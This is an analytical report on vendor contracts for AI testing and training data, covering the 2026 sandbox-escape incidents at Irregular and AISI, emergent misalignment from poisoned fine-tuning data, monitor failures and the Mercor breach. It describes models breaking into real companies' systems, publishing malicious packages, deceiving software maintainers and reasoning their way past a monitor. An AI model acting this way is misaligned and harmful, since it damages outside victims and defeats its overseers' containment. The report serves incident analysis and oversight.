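Testers often work without safeguards, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Once the developer has waived its usage policy and switched off its filters, the private contract and the test environment are the main remaining limits on what happens. A useful exemption from the policy would name the model, the people, the dates, the permitted subjects and the computers. A fictional example might read: "Between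 1 and 14 March, Tester may try to obtain prohibited biological content from Model X on Vendor's test computers. Tester shall not copy that content elsewhere or act on it."

Permissions must pass to subcontractors, just as duties do. If a developer authorises "Vendor and its employees" to jailbreak a model, a tester employed by a staffing firm falls outside the exemption and may breach the usage policy by doing the assigned work. The vendor's contract should specify whether the vendor can extend the permission to subcontractors, and to which ones.

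### What flawed training data can do

A red-teaming vendor matters for safety because it may hold a dangerous model. Research from 2025 suggests that mistakes by a fine-tuning vendor, or sabotage by one of its staff, could also have far-reaching effects, even though the vendor can look like a supplier of ordinary office work.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans and suggestions that could get the user hurt. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

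A comparison model trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone does not explain the change, then. It seems to matter that the assistant was harming a user who had not asked for insecure code. In a further experiment, a model misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the question, so a developer that tested it without the trigger would have noticed almost nothing. A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

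Six thousand examples are not many for a vendor. The people on Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms generated 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each, so two or three of them would have produced as many exchanges as the experiment had examples. The comparison is loose, because a developer mixes such data with much other material and does not train on all of it, while every example in the main experiment was bad. A developer can also repair the damage if it notices the problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI restored a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples.

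OpenAI's supplier code addresses this risk in general terms. Suppliers must keep records of where their data came from, must not conceal safety-relevant defects, and must reduce any "reasonably foreseeable risks" that their materials introduce. A vendor will find it harder to call broad misalignment unforeseeable now that the research is well known. The code sets no numerical standard, but a contract could, for example by requiring a second worker to check one example in twenty, and by requiring the vendor to identify every batch handled by a worker it later dismisses for bad work.

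### Whether the terms can be enforced

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that AI companies' terms of use have much legal force. They argue that the terms resemble copyright licences, but there may be no copyright to license, because model weights (the numbers that training produces) and model outputs largely lack the human authorship that copyright requires. If so, a user who breaks the terms has not infringed copyright, and the developer must rely on other claims.

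A court might strike down a contract term because US copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would create rights equivalent to copyright. Henderson and Lemley think that laws against computer intrusion and bypassing digital locks also offer developers little help. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts for misuse, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce these terms. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst in court, and they would rather have legislators than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid.

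An ordinary contract claim may survive even if copyright does not apply. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence against a man who had resold telephone listings from a CD-ROM, even though it assumed the listings could not be copyrighted. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a different appeals court held that copyright law overrode a lyrics website's contract claim over copying.

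Henderson and Lemley's argument is much stronger against terms for the general public than against a vendor's signed contract. A promise to check that a test computer is isolated, or to report a breach within 48 hours, has nothing to do with copying. The vendor has also negotiated the promise and been paid for it. Privity is the harder problem for developers, because they cannot enforce the vendor's contract against a freelancer who is not a party to it.

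Developers seldom need a court to enforce their usage policies. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to warn users it suspects of a breach, slow or limit their access, or end it. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can do this in minutes, and it works as well against a freelancer four contracts away as against a direct vendor.

A usage policy works only if the developer monitors how its models are used. The setting that kept Anthropic's biological filters off its feedback platforms also turned off logging, according to The Next Web, so reviewers never received traffic that would otherwise have been flagged. Many of the vendors that vetted the workers lacked screening that could have kept out people seeking biological weapons. For eleven months, little except the workers' own restraint enforced the usage policy's ban on such weapons on those platforms. Anthropic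 later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

### An evaluator's terms, as METR reports them

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, is one of the few organisations to publish parts of its terms with a developer. Donations fund METR, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. Losing a developer's goodwill would harm it less than a firm that depends on fees, so its terms may be better than most vendors could get.

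Outside review was useful under the earlier arrangements despite confidentiality. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, Anthropic shared the unredacted report and other materials, and METR included a synopsis of what the public version left out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That report states that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything further that was important to METR's conclusions.

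The terms still favored the developer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions. The review appeared on 20 October, but METR had agreed to do it under older terms. A week earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for their trade secrets.

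Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It would still keep some information from the public because criminals could use it or because it was commercially sensitive. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their findings.

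The first results after the loss of the veto came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help rival developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their content.

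Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, when it could veto everything, but cut a great deal from the November assessment, after it had given up the veto. The October review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November assessment drew on far more private material, so there was probably more to remove.

METR could also publish an unwelcome opinion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July had been low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can trust that METR was free to reach this view, but they can't check it without the missing evidence.

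These terms come from one evaluator and one developer and may not last. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

### Secrecy compared with safety

METR has published a detailed policy on protecting confidential information (METR, 2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives every unreleased model an animal codename, which staff use even when both people in a conversation know the developer. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Staff may not comment on a developer based on private information, and METR warns them that even denying that they have access to a model can reveal something. METR has published no comparable account of what the developers it works with require when an AI agent tries to leave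 a test environment.

OpenAI's published documents have a similar gap. Its Supplier Security Measures have 22 numbered parts, including deadlines for cancelling passwords and named standards for encryption, but none deals specifically with a model that escapes from a test. Their definition of a "Security Incident" covers unauthorised access to or disruption of OpenAI's data inside the supplier's systems. If a model under test breaks into a stranger's server and leaves OpenAI's data untouched, the supplier could argue that no "Security Incident" occurred. The newer supplier code is better on this point because it also counts unauthorised access and "compromised models or systems" as incidents.

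In March 2026, the rules that protect a developer's secrets also kept a theft at METR from becoming a safety problem. METR holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, which a thief could use to do real harm (METR 2026). An attacker stole a METR key from a badly secured application that a researcher had put online, and used up credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks. The key opened only public models, because METR keeps the sensitive ones behind separate barriers and this researcher had no access to them. METR told the developer concerned and later tightened its rules on how employees and contractors use its keys on their own machines.

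Vendors can learn much more from the published documents about how to protect a developer's information than about how to keep a model inside its test environment. This may be because general supplier documents have to suit firms of every kind, including hardware makers. Nearly all of those firms hold confidential information, but very few test dangerous models. Some safety duties are fairly detailed, such as OpenAI's rules on distressing material, and private contracts may contain strict containment rules that outsiders never see.

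The two kinds of duty conflict when a worker sees something wrong. OpenAI prohibits suppliers from stopping anyone who wants to report concerns directly to OpenAI or to a government authority, and its reporting website accepts anonymous reports. Suppliers must also open their internal reporting channels to subcontracted and platform workers. For the freelancer in Nairobi, a single form on OpenAI's website could replace nine days of messages passed up the chain. But the freelancer has to know that the form exists, and the confidentiality agreement with the staffing firm may include only a requirement to keep the work secret.

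## Irregular's cybersecurity tests of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 closely resembled the fictional Nairobi case, in which a tester left a computer connected to the internet and a model broke into a stranger's server. While the testing firm Irregular was measuring how well unreleased models can hack, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the open internet and entered the systems of real organisations.

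None of the published accounts from Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI mentions a subcontractor. Containment failed even though the duty to contain the model apparently had to pass through only one contract.

### The intrusions

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a simulated machine to retrieve hidden data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the company's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online.

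Anthropic searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs. The Next Web (2026) later grouped the OpenAI escape with the Irregular incidents, but OpenAI says they were separate.

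In the most damaging incident, the company Irregular had invented as a target for Claude Opus 4.7 had the same name as a real company's website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, so in four runs it attacked the real one and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company whose infrastructure the model then entered. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after writing in its reasoning that the target was real.

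While collecting material for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. The batch included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September without naming the vendor, which SecurityWeek identified as Irregular. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, most of which had nothing to do with hacking tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anthropic also reported in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company with the matching name, a detail it had not mentioned in July.

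OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website that had the same name as Irregular's fictional target. Two days later, Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside service, which Meta did not identify. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and that an Irregular spokesperson attributed this to the same security issues. Constantin (2026) adds in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular now treats all four developers' disclosures as one issue.

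| Developer | When the intrusions happened | When the developer learned of them | When it told the public | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From January 2026 | 23 and 24 July, from its own review; the fourth in August | 30 July; the fourth on 9 September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta | May | Late July, from Irregular | 6 August | Constantin |
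| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | Sabin |

### How rare the failures were

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, posted in August, says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and that testing before a release typically takes at least thousands of simulations. If a job consists of 5,000 simulations and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 39 percent. Anthropic's first count of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, would still give a 19 percent chance for a job of that size. Both percentages are rough, because the true rate may be lower than Irregular's ceiling and Anthropic has not said how many of the 141,006 runs were Irregular's.

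The jobs also leave little time for anyone to read the transcripts before the developer expects its results. Irregular says its typical turnaround is 48 to 72 hours. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and a 34-hour run takes up nearly half of a 72-hour job. Irregular says the trouble usually started late in a simulation, often hundreds of steps in.

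### Misunderstanding or misconfiguration

Anthropic blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with its partner and, in the same account, calls it a misconfiguration that neither side knew about. Of these two terms, OpenAI uses only "misconfiguration". Irregular says that internet access was "unintentionally made available".

If the contract required an offline machine and Irregular connected it by mistake, Irregular broke the contract. If each side assumed something different and nobody wrote it down, there may have been no breach, and the developer would struggle to recover damages. Irregular's contracts with the four developers are not public, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

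There is some evidence for the second version. A source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access on purpose, to give a realistic picture of what the models could do. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side expected the tests to run differently. This account relies on one anonymous source and is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the tests were meant to be isolated. It would explain why machines stayed online across four clients' tests from January onwards, but a mistake that nobody checked for could have lasted as long.

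In its post, Irregular uses "human oversight" to explain the choice of company name. The firm normally checks that a fictional name does not belong to a real business, but this time it missed a little-known domain. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* presents the phrase as the reason for the breaches generally. However, Irregular gives no comparable explanation of why the machines were online, and a matching name cannot explain the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets.

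Irregular and Anthropic disagree on how many tests were faulty. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and says the disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. In *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, published by the news site The Record, University of Surrey computer scientist Alan Woodward says that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also objects that Irregular offers three explanations for the matching name: a mistake, an obscure domain that a check could miss, and domains registered after a test is designed. Irregular proposes rechecking names before each run, which directly addresses only the last of these.

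Irregular also defends internet access in principle, arguing that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. That is a reasonable argument for a test that both sides designed to run online, but it does not help much here, because Irregular says the access was unintended and the models were told in their prompts that they had none. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests, until it has a new process for containing them.

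Anthropic was more willing to share the blame. It wrote that both companies could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and read the logs more thoroughly. It also said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, though a court would probably not read that promise as an admission of liability.

### The models' own conduct

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, arguing that Claude had attacked real systems because it took them for part of the exercise. In September, the company withdrew much of this account. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It also now faults the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for recklessness, meaning that they were willing to take harmful actions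 to finish a narrow task.

The main evidence comes from reruns in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at particular points in the original transcript and edited what it saw there. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of output from the incident, without the history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the output contained recognisable signs of one.

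The reruns also weakened the most encouraging part of Anthropic's July account, that the research model stopped by itself once it recognised a real target. In most of the reruns the model kept attacking, so the original stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

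Newer models did better but were still unsafe. In a simulated repeat of the software-package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the repeat was in fact a simulation, as the models' outputs stated.

All this is hard to reconcile with Irregular's view in August that the matching-name incident showed nothing notable about any particular model. Anthropic says that it had described milder forms of both faults in its system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model. A vendor can prepare only for hazards it knows about, so a testing contract could require the developer to list a model's known faults before handing it over. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic gave Irregular such a warning. The models' conduct does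 not excuse leaving the machines connected to the internet, and Anthropic itself believes that none of this would have happened if the machines had been offline.

### Checking isolation and reading the logs

Anthropic wrote the sentence telling the model that it had no internet access, but the machines belonged to Irregular's test environment, so Anthropic did not control whether the sentence was true. Anthropic admitted on 31 August that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on scope with outside testers, sets expectations for isolation, handles requests for internet access and decides when a test must stop. The choice of topics suggests, but does not establish, that OpenAI had not settled all of them with Irregular in writing.

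Both sides could also have noticed the intrusions afterwards. Anthropic had the transcripts but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them, and it says its monitoring had missed third-party tests in particular. Irregular argues that such logs are hard to monitor because the model is supposed to be attacking something, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything it does.

Irregular has a point about tests that run online, where software has to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. An offline test needs a much simpler rule, because any connection to an outside address is wrong. The search was also quick once it started. Anthropic began reading transcripts on Thursday 23 July, found suspicious ones the same day, halted all its cybersecurity tests, and had identified the first three incidents by Friday, although the records of at least one had existed since April.

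### Who told whom

At Irregular, news of the breach first passed down the chain from developer to vendor, rather than up from a freelancer as in the fictional case. Anthropic found the problem, and on Monday 27 July it told Irregular and contacted the three affected organisations. Irregular told OpenAI, another client, on Wednesday, and its spokesperson says that all the relevant developers heard in late July.

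The victims waited much longer. At least six months passed between the January intrusion and its discovery in August, and the companies that Gemini entered in May could not have heard from Google before late July. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached first had noticed anything. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and examined it only after an unrelated event. A reporting deadline that runs from awareness would not have helped during those months, but a duty to review the transcripts within, say, a week of each job would have started that deadline running.

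The accounts are also vague about who was responsible for informing the victims. Google says its own team contacted them. OpenAI writes that affected parties "were notified" but does not say who notified them, and Irregular says it "ensured" this happened. If a contract does not assign this task, the vendor and the developer can each assume that the other has done it.

### What Irregular would not say

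In early August, The Record asked Irregular whether its flaw had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was ongoing and that the company could not "go into further details", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google was also affected, and Irregular later said it had told the relevant developers in late July. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’ that led to Meta* had reported that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer.

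Irregular has not fully explained its silence. The most likely reason is that it had promised its clients confidentiality, or at least left it to them to announce their own incidents. In its August post, the firm says it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" out of respect for their processes. That was not quite accurate, because Google did not comment until about five weeks later. Later in the post, Irregular says the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish, which is more accurate.

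Google said nothing about the intrusions because it felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

For seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, the public could not know how many developers the flaw had affected. The vendor knew but did not say, and each developer spoke only for itself. Confidentiality clauses could allow the vendor to publish the number of affected clients, without naming them, after a fixed period. In this case, the number would not have revealed any trade secrets, though it might have embarrassed Google, because reporters would soon have guessed that it was one of the clients.

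Irregular was a shared supplier, so one fault in its test environment exposed four developers at once, and none of them had any obvious way of learning about the others' tests. Sharing a supplier also helped, because one developer's search led to warnings for the other three. A contract could require the vendor to tell every client when it finds a fault in equipment or software that they share.

### When the internet access was deliberate

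The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had a separate incident in the same month. It is a useful comparison because, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose and switched off some safety filters.

AISI gave several models the same hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI figures reported in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included creating false identities, deceiving a software project's maintainers and trying to insert malicious code into the project. AISI told The Record that it had found no resulting harm.

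About 8 percent of the runs went wrong, compared with less than 0.01 percent in Irregular's tests. The tasks and the mix of models differed, so the ratio between the two rates means little. But a model that has been told it may use the internet has more opportunity to misuse it than one that finds a connection by accident.

A flow-down clause on isolation would have been irrelevant because AISI ran the tests itself and had planned the internet connection. It could have run them offline, but they would have measured something else. Suing would not have helped either, since a contract binds the tester, and here it was the model that went outside the agreed limits.

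Clearer instructions might have helped. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI regards this as a possible contributing cause. The blogger Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had no network sandbox, given that it had also switched off the filters. A contract can require better prompts and a list of permitted websites, but it cannot guarantee that a capable model will keep to them.

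AISI monitored its test better than Irregular and its clients monitored theirs. The test began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the activity within about an hour. Three days is still a long time for a model to have undetected access to outsiders' systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests.

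### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

On 31 August, Anthropic published practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. It had asked all of these organisations to commit to the practices, and it restarted external cybersecurity tests on that basis. The table lists each practice with the evidence that a developer could demand. The second and third columns are this report's assessment.

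| Practice | Evidence a developer could demand | Can it be checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation | Automatic records of attempts to connect | Largely, if the records go straight to the developer |
| Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision | Transcripts of the attempts | Partly, since a failed escape does not prove that no way out exists |
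| Confirm that the challenge can be solved | A worked solution | Yes at the outset, but a target can go offline later |
| State in every prompt what is in and out of scope | The prompts themselves | Yes |
| Monitor runs live, alert a person and end any run that breaks the limits | The response to a staged breach | Partly |

The first practice would have made the most difference. In all four of Anthropic's incidents the internet connection was open, and a program that tried to load an outside web page before each run would probably have revealed this. The developer should receive the result automatically, because a vendor that forgets to run the check may also forget to report that it was missed.

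Anthropic wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), so that the limit still applies if somebody has left the connection open. A false claim misleads the model, as it did at Irregular. This rule is the easiest to verify because, when a model runs on Anthropic's own systems, Anthropic can search every prompt for the required wording without a site visit.

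Whether a challenge can be solved bears on several of the incidents. Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to the internet after they failed to reach their intended targets. A model that cannot finish a task legitimately will often try another way. The vendor can prove that a challenge works by solving it once, but would have to solve it again whenever the environment changed. A turnaround of 48 to 72 hours gives the vendor an obvious reason to skip the repeat, so a developer that wants these checks may have to accept slower results.

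Monitoring is harder to judge from outside. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. But when it tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. A vendor's assurance that it has a monitor is therefore not enough for a developer. The developer could stage a harmless breach without warning and measure how long the run continues. A simple alarm on outside connections is also worth having, because it goes off regardless of the model's reasoning.

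For tests that still need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits. These decisions are made case by case with no published standard, so outsiders cannot check them.

The published practices also set no deadline for telling Anthropic about a breach, include no procedure for informing victims, grant no right of inspection and don't mention subcontractors. A vendor could follow all of them while using a subcontractor that followed none. Private contracts may cover these points. In September, Anthropic described the practices as requirements that partners "must meet" before they run such models. That is stronger than asking for a commitment, but Anthropic hasn't said whether the practices are now contract terms. It can put pressure on a tester mainly by withholding the next model.

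*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* fills part of the gap on reporting. The US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published it in October 2026 for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. Three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. All ten are voluntary, whereas some states have passed laws that require incident reporting.

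### The investigations and the question of liability

METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. Its first term was eight weeks, and the two can extend it. No findings appear to have been published by early December 2026. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues published a review of Anthropic's risk report, which was separate from this investigation. METR has also made an initial scan of its own evaluations, and by the end of August it had no evidence that any model had hacked a third party in them.

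Two other promised accounts seem to be unpublished. Irregular announced a white paper on how to run such tests safely, including standards for internet access, but gave no date. Meta told The New York Times (*How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*) that it would publish a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts. Without these accounts, Anthropic's reports remain by far the most detailed evidence, but Anthropic has an interest in how the blame is divided. The September revision makes the reports more credible, because it made Anthropic's own models look worse.

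The legal consequences were unclear in August, when Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer The Record's questions about whether any victim was considering a lawsuit or whether the police had been in touch. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that lawmakers from both US parties and state law enforcement officials were calling for new scrutiny and regulation.

The victims had no contract with the vendor or the developers over these tests, so they would have to rely on general law, such as negligence or the rules against computer intrusion. A liability cap between Irregular and a developer generally can't limit the victims' claims, because the victims never agreed to it. According to the security company ImmuniWeb, a California law in force since January 2026 also stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It is unsettled whether the vendor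 that left the connection open or the developer that supplied the model would have to pay.

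## The Mercor breach and the access to Claude Mythos Preview

Irregular, where containment failed, was a firm that the developers had hired themselves. The data breach at Mercor in March 2026 began further down the supply chain, in free software that Mercor used. According to Bloomberg, details leaked from Mercor helped outsiders gain access in April to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because attackers could misuse its hacking capabilities.

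Mercor hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a major breach.

### From a free library to Mercor's files

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI models. BerriAI, a start-up, maintains it and publishes new versions in a public repository, from which many companies' systems download them automatically. According to Compliance Hub, a group known as TeamPCP obtained BerriAI's publishing credentials and uploaded two versions that collected passwords and access keys from any machine that installed them. The two versions were available for about 40 minutes, and thousands of systems downloaded them.

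The security firm Datadog, cited by TechInformed, traced the campaign from Trivy, a tool that scans code for weaknesses, on 19 March to BerriAI's LiteLLM on 24 March. Compliance Hub dates the LiteLLM attack to 27 March, but that is hard to reconcile with Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to workers in June. In it, Mercor says the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor also says it "quickly detected and blocked" the activity, though by those dates the intruder had access for up to a week.

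The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor and began auctioning it. Most of the alleged data, about three terabytes, was files containing video interviews and the passports workers had supplied to prove their identity. The rest included a 211-gigabyte user database and 939 gigabytes of source code. Mercor has not confirmed these volumes.

Mercor (2026) announced in June that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. One of the lawsuits proposes a class of more than 40,000 people. Both could be right, because 40,000 is less than 1 percent of five million.

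The developers worried that Mercor's files could reveal how they train their models. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) calls this perhaps the industry's most closely guarded secret. Mercor says the effect on customers' information was very limited because many of them run the work on their own platforms. That is plausible, but "many" implies that some do not, and Mercor shared its specific findings only with the customers concerned.

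### A cause below every contract

Even a perfect flow-down clause would probably not have covered this, because a company that installs an open-source library usually signs no subcontract and just accepts a standard licence, which typically disclaims all warranties. The makers of Trivy were one step further removed in the supply chain.

A developer's contract can make a vendor responsible for the software the vendor chooses to use. With that term, Mercor would be in breach regardless of who poisoned the library. It is not known whether any developer's contract included such a term, and any claim would be subject to any liability cap the parties had agreed.

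LiteLLM's users had no contract, but they had two security certifications that BerriAI advertised: SOC 2, an auditor's report on a company's security controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. BerriAI obtained both through Delve, a firm that automates compliance work. Two plaintiffs in Texas, Heidi White and Kristen Beltran, allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports from identical templates, with the auditors' conclusions written before clients supplied any evidence. Delve denies the accusation, according to a Business Insider article that Corrmag reposted. BerriAI has since left Delve and said it would seek new certification elsewhere.

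Mercor was not a Delve client. But if a developer had used an audit right to ask Mercor how it vetted LiteLLM, Mercor might well have cited these certificates. The developer would then have had to go two companies further down the supply chain to find out whether the certificates were reliable.

### How the developers reacted

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a WIRED report reposted as AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Other leading developers were reconsidering their work with the company. OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said its users' data was not involved, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*. GRC Report wrote that Anthropic had yet to comment, while The Next Web wrote that Anthropic was investigating.

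Nobody has reported which contract term Meta relied on. It was most likely a right to suspend work after a security incident, but this is an inference. If Meta orders work project by project, it may have been able to stop ordering without such a right.

The pause also hurt contractors who were not at fault. Claw Times, a secondary source, reports that contractors on Meta's projects got no direct explanation and could not log paid hours until work resumed. Some of them may have lost their income and had their personal data exposed in the same month.

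In its June statement, Mercor claimed that every leading AI developer had recently given it more work. If that includes Meta, the pause lasted less than three months. But Mercor did not name Meta, and it has an interest in reassuring other clients.

### What Mercor owed its workers

Mercor's clients are well protected against its workers. Each worker signs a confidentiality and inventions agreement as well as a standard worker agreement, and Mercor tells workers that it cannot remove or amend individual sections. Its published conduct rules make prompts, project materials and client information confidential. A program called Insightful takes screenshots of the worker's computer while the paid timer runs. A worker who breaks the rules can lose pay for the affected work, be taken off the project or, in the most serious cases, lose access to the platform. The duty of confidentiality, at least,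 seems to reach the individual worker at the end of the contracting chain.

Mercor's published promises to workers are much vaguer. A September 2025 copy of Mercor's *Terms of service* contains nothing on data security. It requires workers to get Mercor's consent before working for its clients within two years of leaving, and it allows Mercor to change the terms without prior notice. In a 2024 copy of its *Privacy Policy*, Mercor says it is committed to protecting workers' information, but workers must accept that interview recordings may go to outside AI companies. Mercor may have replaced both documents since, and the worker agreement may contain firmer promises. On its current help page, Mercor tells workers that their data "remains secure".

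The developers' contracts might not have filled this gap. A stolen scan of a worker's passport falls outside the definition of a security incident in OpenAI's published security terms, and the worker generally could not enforce those terms anyway, because under the doctrine of privity only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

The remaining duties are those that exist without a contract, such as the duty to take reasonable care and the laws that require companies to notify people after a data breach. Mercor emailed its workers about the incident in early April. On 25 and 26 June, almost three months after the intruder's access ended, it told the affected individuals which of their data had been taken and offered them two years of free credit monitoring. Mercor says it needed the time to be accurate. Suppliers must now notify OpenAI of even a suspected incident within 48 hours. The comparison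 is a little unfair, since a first warning takes less work than a review of terabytes of files, but nothing Mercor has published gives workers a comparable deadline.

### The contractors' lawsuits

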